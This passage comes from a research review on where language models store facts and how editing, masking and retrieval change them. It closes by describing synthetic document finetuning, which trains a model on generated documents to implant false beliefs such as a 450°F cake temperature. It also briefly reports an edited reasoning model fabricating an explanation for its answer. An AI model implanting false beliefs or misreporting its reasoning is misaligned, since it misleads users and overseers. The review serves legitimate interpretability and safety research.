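The lengths count the initial code as a layer, so a main path contains about five ordinary layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Most paths in LLaMA are unbroken runs of layers, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

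The end of a path isn't always a complete record of the fact. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the name's vectors from that point on with those for another person, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so the final vectors were necessary. But when they supplied the original vectors only to the later layers and gave all the earlier ones the other person's activations, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In those cases, processing the rest of the prompt also required information from earlier stages of the path.

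Hochman and colleagues conclude that models distribute the storage of a fact across several layers. The paths are good evidence that recall takes several steps, but weaker evidence about storage. A necessary layer might supply part of the fact, or it might only combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into a form that a later layer can look up. The alternative paths don't settle this either, because a path counts as an alternative if it differs from the main path at all. The main path and an alternative could therefore both pass through a single layer that holds the fact.

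It is also unclear whether a model ever uses its alternative paths in normal operation, since Hochman and colleagues warn that these may be leftovers from training that work only under their intervention. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers repeated the search without inserting another person's activations, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended almost four layers later on average, while the main paths barely changed. But the search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations of layers, so it may have missed many other working paths.

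### Which findings conflict

Several apparent contradictions disappear if we distinguish where a model holds a fact, what causes the model to recall it, and where an edit can change it. Meng and colleagues found vectors that cause recall, while Hase and colleagues found layers where an edit works, and both results can be correct. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes any necessary step in the computation, wherever the model holds the fact, though they didn't test this by making edits. The mismatch between tracing and editing results does undermine the practice of using tracing to choose a layer and then treating a successful edit there as confirmation that the layer held the fact.

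Entity cells are compatible with long computation paths for a similar reason. One neuron could control access to all of a model's knowledge about a person while many layers supply the details.

Dai and colleagues' findings conflict with Chen and colleagues', because both groups looked for neurons that cause recall, using the same collection of facts and, in part, the same score. Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that most wordings of a fact didn't share, but Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B this would discard most of the neurons for most facts. The assumption that different wordings share neurons may hold better in older models such as BERT, since GPT-2 had the fewest inconsistent facts of the three models Chen and colleagues tested. Choe and colleagues' results on Qwen also conflict with the view that MLPs dominate recall in every transformer, because both are about what causes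 recall. The most likely explanation is that model families differ.

None of these experiments directly tests how a model holds a fact, but together they make it unlikely that the same few neurons hold a fact for every wording of the question. A fact could still have a compact location that no single neuron reveals. If a model represents a fact as one direction across thousands of neurons, a ranking of individual neurons could select a different handful for each wording, even though the direction stayed the same. To test this, researchers need units other than neurons, such as features extracted with sparse autoencoders.

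## Searching for the units in which a model represents what it knows

Since 2023, researchers have looked for directions spread over many neurons mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on a language model's activations.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and save its internal vectors at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of directions, called a dictionary:

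x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x is the saved vector, each d is a direction, each z is the amount of that direction (zero or more), and b is a constant. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the z's from x, and the other half, the decoder, holds the d's. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

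The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of directions, so most of the z's end up at zero, and λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent. They work out what a latent stands for by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Nothing in the training refers to meaning, but researchers hope the directions that rebuild each vector from the fewest entries are also the ones the model uses.

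The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents each on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose running vector has 2,304 numbers. They set the number of latents active at a time to between 80 and 320.

### A unit for Paris is not a unit for a fact

One of the best-known features is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how it responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages, to indirect descriptions and even to pictures. When the Anthropic researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

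This feature represents a concept rather than a claim about the bridge, and the model could use it equally well in true and false sentences about the bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model learns facts by connecting features, such as those for Michael Jordan and basketball player. On this account, the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) would involve a feature for the tower, a feature for the city and a learned link from one to the other.

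An autoencoder trained on activations finds features for concepts, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris, but not the link between them. That link is in the weights that turn one activation into another, so even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts would not be a list of the facts it knows. Control over a concept also would not give control over a single fact. Suppressing the Paris feature would probably disturb the model's answers about the Louvre and Notre-Dame as well as the Eiffel Tower.

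### Different dictionaries find different units

A dictionary might still contain a latent that seems to stand for a whole fact, but researchers choose how many latents to train, and this choice affects which units they find. In one early case, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on the same units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 768 to 98,304 latents.

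The researchers tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checking whether it then rebuilt the model's vectors more accurately. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind tended to make the smallest dictionary more accurate, so it had missed some things altogether.

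Larger dictionaries also combine things that smaller ones keep apart, and Leask and colleagues trace this to the penalty in training. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a vector contains one unit of each. A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two latents at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a single latent for blue squares needs only that one at strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.4λ. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so the lower penalty leads training to combine the two when the dictionary has room, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Similarly, a latent for "the Eiffel Tower in Paris" could appear only because the two often occur together.

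To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that an earlier one had found. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a direction's pieces and asked it to pick that direction from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

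Einstein's case shows that concepts and facts can be hard to separate. Being a scientist is a fact about Einstein, but "scientist" also seems to be part of the direction that represents him. If the model relies on that overlap to answer questions about his profession, editing the answer would mean changing the representation of Einstein. The experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the overlap in this way.

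Some latents also stay inactive on inputs they seem to cover. Suppose one latent responds to French cities and another to Paris. Since Paris is always a French city, training can reduce the sparsity penalty by building "French city" into the Paris latent and leaving the general one inactive for Paris. Someone who switched off the general latent to suppress knowledge of French cities would then miss Paris. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this effect, called feature absorption, using latents for the first letter of a word in published autoencoders for Gemma 2. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer latents active at once.

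### Comparison with random directions

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made vectors by adding about 20 of them at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs on these vectors, each with exactly 3,200 latents.

A design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each vector, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. The other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the vectors. In a more realistic test, where a few directions were common and most were rare, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common. Missing rare directions is a serious weakness in a tool for studying knowledge, because much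 of a model's knowledge is about people and places that rarely come up.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores can detect such failures in real models. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each one fixed at random values, or held close to them. In their main comparison, these versions did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
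|---|---|---|
| Variation in the vectors explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatically written descriptions fit the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units a model uses. It doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless, because the rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn. In one version even the random directions could move, as long as each kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can meet that limit and still overlap by 0.6 with a direction the model uses.

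### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the links between features as well as the features themselves. For example, they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

They used a method from Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what the MLPs add to the running vector, in this case with 30 million features. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another on this prompt, discarded the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The main route to the answer was:

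1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. These features and the Texas features together activate features that favour "Austin".

This diagram describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also found California features using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

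This is strong evidence that the model can combine two facts when a question needs both. It doesn't have to store a separate entry for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a list of what it knows would need a rule for whether to include answers it can work out. If the model combines facts, changing one could also automatically change some answers that depend on it. For example, if an editor changed the capital of Texas to Houston at the point where the model retrieves it, the answer to the question about Dallas should change too.

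Lindsey and colleagues also found a "shortcut" that operates alongside the two-step route. If the shortcut goes straight from Dallas to Austin, the model could still give the old answer after the edit. Their experiments don't show whether it would, because they changed activations on individual prompts, not the weights.

The link from Dallas to Texas is the closest thing in this example to a unit for a fact. But it joins two groups of features that people assembled, and its strength is specific to one prompt. Chen and colleagues' finding that different wordings depend on different neurons suggests that the model might use other links for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes, and report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

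Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially from trying to break models down fully into interpretable components towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. The team's main stated reasons are practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change is not a judgement on whether such components exist.

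### Reading facts from neurons

Researchers adopted learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to have no clear meaning. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to read facts directly from neurons by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers, after which a simple classifier could read the sport from the model's internal vector. But they couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers looked up the sport. They suggested that this might be unavoidable for memorised facts. No general rule connects athletes' names to their sports, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find.

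Later work has made neurons look more useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons could almost fully account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. Sparse autoencoders need about as many units for the same task. They also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-trained version of Llama. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer.

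The neurons match the names of their groups only loosely. The Dallas group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. Neither is a unit for Dallas or for the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the strongest case for neurons in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that a neuron usually has one function, which gradually extends to related things. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its design and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

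Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron can have two jobs, one for each pole, without lowering this figure. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general.

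*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

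Some researchers do not accept the broader conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have clear meanings, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing what the model computes with them.

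inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Tigges and colleagues' test to 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, larger models could manage with a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a person explaining one answer from a larger model may therefore have more of them to consider.

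### One job, many facts

Even if each neuron had a single function, facts would not necessarily be separable. An entity cell, which responds to one person or thing, affects many facts about it. Similarly, a neuron that only makes "Paris" more likely could help the model recall the location of every landmark in the city.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real neuron of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. It makes "John" more likely both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is activated by two unrelated concepts but adds the same thing to the running vector in both cases. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90%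 depends largely on what the neurons respond to, so their figure can't confirm it.

Shone and Dunlap also tested facts directly. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This contradicts the storage claim if that claim means each fact has a few neurons to itself. The content claim could still be true, since people may be able to recognise a fact from the neurons that take part in recalling it.

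Readable neurons could also help an editor predict side effects. Someone who wanted the model to forget who wrote the fourth Gospel could see that switching off the "John" neuron might also damage its answer about the password cracker. Weakening only the links from the Gospel to that neuron would be safer, but recall usually involves many neurons, so the editor would probably have to find and weaken several other routes to the same answer.

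## Editing one fact in a pretrained model and checking what else changes

The most direct test of the independence claim is to change one fact in an ordinary pretrained model and see which other answers change. Researchers usually check four things. Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome:

| Test | Example question | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
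| Success | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Rome |
| Paraphrase | Where would I go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome |
| Untouched facts | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | Paris |
| Entailed changes | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Italy |

Ren and colleagues call these reliability, generalization, locality and portability, and other papers use other names.

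The results depend on how strict each test is. When an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, some tests require only that Rome become more probable than Paris, while others require Rome to be the model's top answer. The facts that should stay the same include the same kind of fact about other subjects, such as the Louvre's city, and other facts about the same subject, such as the tower's height. A method can leave the Louvre's city unchanged and still alter the tower's height. A question about the edit's consequences is useful only if the edit changes the correct answer. Asking which currency a visitor to the tower needs would not test the edit, because France and Italy both use the euro.

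### RippleEdits

Early evaluations concentrated on success, paraphrases and untouched facts. Cohen and colleagues added a broad test of entailed changes with RippleEdits, the benchmark they published in 2023. It has six criteria, and most of them apply to the Eiffel Tower edit:

- Logical generalization: the model should apply general rules to the new fact. The tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, so the tower is in Italy.
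- Compositionality I: the model should combine the new fact with what it knows about the new answer. The mayor of the tower's city is now the mayor of Rome.
- Compositionality II: the model should reach the new fact from another subject. The city with Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower is now Rome.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for other names, such as "La Tour Eiffel".
- Preservation: if a relation allows several answers, adding one should leave the others in place. This does not apply to a building's city, but it would apply to a list of its architects.
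- Relation specificity: other facts about the tower, such as its height, should stay the same.

The first four criteria test whether the model also makes the changes that follow from an edit, and the last two test for side effects. The benchmark has 4,000 edits according to the data section, but 5,000 according to the abstract. Half of the 4,000 are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The rest are false facts, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions, all within two steps of the edited fact. The benchmark does not check distant facts, such as whether editing France's capital changes the model's figure for Poland's population.

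Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to make the weight changes. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, but average scores still ranged from only 38% to 66%. Models scored at least 86.8% on the aliasing test. On GPT-2 XL, however, the three methods scored between 14% and 39% on logical generalization, the two kinds of composition and relation specificity. Scores were especially low for popular subjects. With ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because an edit to a popular subject has more consequences.

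For comparison, the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". This worked much better. The table shows the scores for LLaMA 7B:

| Test | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization, random subjects | 54.3% | 71.1% |
| Logical generalization, popular subjects | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Relation specificity, random subjects | 38.9% | 69.6% |
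| Relation specificity, popular subjects | 20.6% | 78.0% |

The two columns do not cover exactly the same edits, because each includes only the edits that succeeded with that method. But the gap is large enough to show that, with the fact in the prompt, the model could often work out consequences that it missed after ROME had changed its weights. The last two rows show that the model also got 22% to 30% of the other questions about the same subject wrong when the fact was in the prompt, although its weights had not changed. Some errors that look like damage to stored facts may therefore arise while the model is producing an answer.

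### Chains that lead back to the old fact

An edit can pass the success test even though the old fact is still easy to work out. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. They had drawn up 100 chains of up to five questions that led from Harry to Hogwarts, such as asking for his house, Gryffindor, and then which school Gryffindor belongs to. The edit passed the success test completely, but 80 of the 100 still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time.

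To measure how much of the old fact survives, they multiply the probabilities of the original answers along each chain:

recovery = product of the probabilities after the edit / product before the edit

If a model gave both answers in a two-question chain with certainty before the edit, and gives them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 afterwards, the recovery is 0.72. In the average over all chains, shorter chains count for more. Baser and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,406 chains, mostly about other subjects, and compared five methods on three models. RECT and PRUNE are methods that try to limit the damage from weight changes. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

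| Method | Success | Recovery of the old fact | Related facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

Low recovery may not be a good sign, because general damage to the model also lowers the score. A chain fails if any of its links fails, so an edit that reduced the probability of every answer by 13% would leave a five-question chain with about half its strength. ROME had the lowest recovery and also preserved the fewest related facts, which suggests that it removed the old answer partly by damaging the links around it.

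In principle, an editor could do well on both measures, because the score for related facts leaves out facts about Harry himself. The editor could change his house and teachers without changing any of the model's knowledge about Hogwarts. But the edit doesn't specify his new house or teachers, so someone would have to choose them.

Most of these benchmarks replace true answers with false ones. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) instead collected more than 6,000 false statements that models had made on 26 topics. It reports that editing methods mostly had limited success in correcting them, so the poor results are not only due to asking models to accept falsehoods.

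### Editing a fact together with its consequences

Some newer methods take a list of related facts along with the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often five existing methods failed on GPT-J. On average, the edited model made 62.5% of the entailed changes, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit made more of the entailed changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but it also made more of the other facts wrong (71.2% against 65.9%).

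Huang and colleagues argue that the two failures are connected because one table of weights has to produce all the answers. If two facts have keys 0.1 apart and the editor needs their values to be 10 apart, the table must stretch the difference between the keys by a factor of at least 100. Such a table can also turn small differences between other keys into large differences between their values. Huang and colleagues found that entailed changes succeeded most often when the keys of the related facts were moderately close, and that side effects became more common the closer protected facts were to the edit.

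Joint Neighborhood Optimization computes the new values for a fact and its consequences together before changing any weights. It discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, and it limits how much a fact's value can change if its key resembles that of a protected fact. It rejects an edit if too many of the computed values would fail to produce the right answers.

On Llama 3 8B, over 839 edits, the method scored between 58% and 73% on three tests of changes that should follow from an edit, while the best competing scores ranged from 49% to 69%. On two tests of facts that should stay the same, it scored 72% and 64%, compared with 59% and 50% for the best competitors. These scores include the 3.7% of edits that the method rejected.

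All the methods in this comparison received the related facts and edited them too. The results therefore measure how well a method can install a list of changes, not whether editing one fact alone also changes the facts that follow from it. Failing to make entailed changes and damaging other facts may also be less closely connected than the argument suggests. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of the method that protects other facts, scores for those facts fell by 16 and 19 points, while scores for entailed changes fell by less than two.

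### Where side effects fall

Other facts about the edited subject are especially likely to change. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities and edited them with ROME. The edited models retained facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact in at least 99% of cases, but retained facts that shared its subject in only 17% to 57%. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model would probably still place the Louvre in Paris, but it could give a different height for the tower.

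ROME's design makes this likely, because the value it rewrites is used for every question about the subject. Takahashi and colleagues also found that editing a well-connected entity did more damage. In their more realistic set of facts, where a few entities had many connections, the rank correlation between an entity's number of connections and the damage was 0.82 to 0.94. Part of this correlation arises because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage.

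Other researchers have tried to predict the effects of an edit before making it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient records how much the probability of its answer would change if each weight increased slightly. If an editor moves the weights a small distance along the gradient of fact x, the effect on another fact y is approximately:

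change in P(y) = distance moved × length of y's gradient × cosine of the angle between the gradients

GradSim is the cosine between the gradients for two facts, x and y. If the gradients are at right angles, the cosine is zero and a small update for x does not change y. After ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well the changes entailed by an edit succeeded. In this study, it had no significant correlation with side effects on facts that should have stayed the same.

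Their examples show that similarity inside the model can differ from logical connection. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". In a bilingual model, edits made in Chinese or English often failed to carry over to the other language, and the gradients for the two versions of a fact were nearly at right angles.

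Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a measure called CLaRE. For each fact, they take the model's running vector at the last token of the subject, in one middle layer. They then compute the cosine between the vectors for two facts, which requires no gradients. CLaRE was 2.7 times as fast as GradSim on average, and it stores 6 to 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 6 to 32 gigabytes for GradSim.

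To test it, they edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods and measured how far the models' outputs shifted on facts they had not edited. CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the shift ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. GradSim did better here than in Qin and colleagues' test of unrelated facts, possibly because this test didn't measure whether an answer became more or less probable.

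These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work in practice. The researchers chose 1,000 pairs of facts per model to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Their separate comparison of layers also gives lower figures for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88. And a shift in the output doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. Still, an editor could use CLaRE to choose which facts to check. In GPT-J, it linked Kate Winslet's British citizenship to 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427.

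### One mask for many edits

Although ROME calculates a separate weight change for each fact, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that many edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a table of ones and zeros the same size as the edited weight table. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry sets a weight to zero wherever the mask has a zero.

A single mask was trained on 3,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, each made in a separate copy of the model. The training objective favored a mask that made the old answer more probable than the new one, switched off few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. The resulting mask switched off about 10% of the weights in the edited weight matrix.

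On 1,700 edits not used to train it, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 82% of cases, and the model's top prediction matched the original model's in 77%. The mask also reversed 77% of edits involving kinds of relation absent from its training, although a similar mask for Llama 3.2 3B reversed only 59%. With the mask kept in place while ROME made new edits, their success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

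Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the model and suppress it by making the new answer outweigh it. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Later attention layers then also responded much more strongly, while the contributions of later MLPs followed roughly their usual pattern. The mask removed most of the extra attention.

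The results are good evidence that the information behind the old answer survives the edit. One mask cannot contain the answers to 1,700 facts that were not in its training data, so the edited model must still hold most of the information needed to produce them. Because the training and test facts involved the same ten relations, the mask may have learned to favour common answers. That could explain some of the drop on new relations, but probably not how often the original top prediction returned.

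The evidence that edits don't overwrite facts is weaker, because ROME adds a change to the existing table. In the earlier example, an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's scores for Paris and Rome from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Cancelling 60% of that change makes the scores (6, 4), which puts Paris ahead again. An edit could therefore be reversible whether it replaced the fact in this table or suppressed a copy elsewhere. Holmov and colleagues also reversed over 90% of edits without training a mask, by switching off the 30% of weights that each edit had changed most.

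The attention results don't settle the question either. In Meng and colleagues' account of ordinary recall, attention carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt, so a strong new value should produce a strong attention signal even if it has overwritten the old one. The blocking experiment shows that the masked weights matter, but 38% of edits succeeded without them. Switching off any tenth of a layer might also make editing harder. A comparison with random masks of the same size would help separate these explanations.

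Holmov and colleagues also suggest that suppression explains why entailed changes fail. If so, edited models should often give their original answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models and found the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. The rest were evasions, such as "unknown", or other wrong answers. The share could be higher for entailed changes alone, because the sample included questions whose answers should not have changed, but suppression is still unlikely to be the whole explanation.

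### Retrieval instead of new weights

Developers can also update a model's answers without changing its weights. SCR, a retrieval method that Ren and colleagues used for comparison, stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for each question. The researchers let each model write its answer freely and used another language model to judge its meaning. This test is harder than the usual one, which checks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

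The table gives the percentages for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a sequence of edits:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Untouched facts | Entailed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Ren and colleagues define the score for untouched facts as agreement with the original model. The unedited model should then score 100%, but it scores lower, so the table seems to count correct answers instead. AlphaEdit therefore lost about half of the correct answers the model started with, while SCR lost none.

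AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 69.5% success, but it scored only 8.6% on entailed changes. After an edit, the reasoning model sometimes began with the right word, then returned to the old fact as it reasoned, or produced a fabricated explanation that made its answer seem coherent.

How much weight editing damages a model's general abilities depends on the method. The reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics fell almost to zero after 100 edits with ROME or RECT, but barely changed after 100 with AlphaEdit. Retrieval allows faster updates than weight editing, but it slows the model's answers, which weight editing does not. Ren and colleagues say their results do not justify rejecting weight editing altogether.

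Like the success of added modules, SCR's success is weak evidence about whether the weights store facts separately, because the new facts are outside the weights. SCR also failed more than half of the tests of changes that the new facts entail. Since it supplies the new fact as text, at least some of these failures probably come from limits in the model's reasoning rather than from the editing.

### Which claims the two failures count against

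Editing one fact in a model doesn't produce all the changes it should, and it produces some that it shouldn't. Neither failure affects the scoring claim, which is only about the text.

When an edit changes one fact but not the others that should change with it, this creates a difficulty for the content claim. If a model answers "Rome" to a direct question but reaches Paris through a chain of other questions, it is unclear which city belongs on the list of what it knows. The editing method probably causes much of this inconsistency, since LLaMA drew many more of the right conclusions when the new fact was in its prompt, but SCR's results suggest that better editing would not remove all of it. The missing changes don't count against the storage claim or the independence claim, since a database with separate records for the tower's city and country would also keep the old country after an edit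 to the city.

Side effects are the main evidence against the claim that one can change a fact alone, but one method's failure doesn't show that every method would fail. ROME damages other facts about the same subject, as we would expect from a method that rewrites a value they all use. LLaMA's errors with unchanged weights suggest that some of the changed answers may not reflect damage to stored facts.

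But the editing method probably does not fully explain the disturbance. CLaRE uses only the unedited model, and it predicted the pattern of disturbance for five different editing methods. That pattern must therefore depend partly on how the model already represents its facts. All five methods rewrite MLP weights in similar ways, though, so a very different kind of edit might disturb other facts less. The claim that facts are independent is most doubtful for facts with similar internal representations, including many that are not logically related.

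The same results are weaker evidence about storage, because an edit can disturb facts stored in other weights. The old answers that Holmov and colleagues recovered could have come from other layers, which would be evidence against each fact having a single location, or from the original values in the edited table, which would be compatible with a single location.

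## Teaching a model a false fact through many documents

Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome gives it one new answer but no account of how the tower got there. Synthetic document finetuning instead trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all present the false fact as true and fill in the details around it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which edits single statements.

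### From one false fact to 40,000 documents

One of their 24 false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which this is true. It gives background, reasons and consequences, and includes related falsehoods, such as that bakers use frozen butter. A description like this can settle questions that a bare statement leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse-cube law.

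The rest of the process has three steps:

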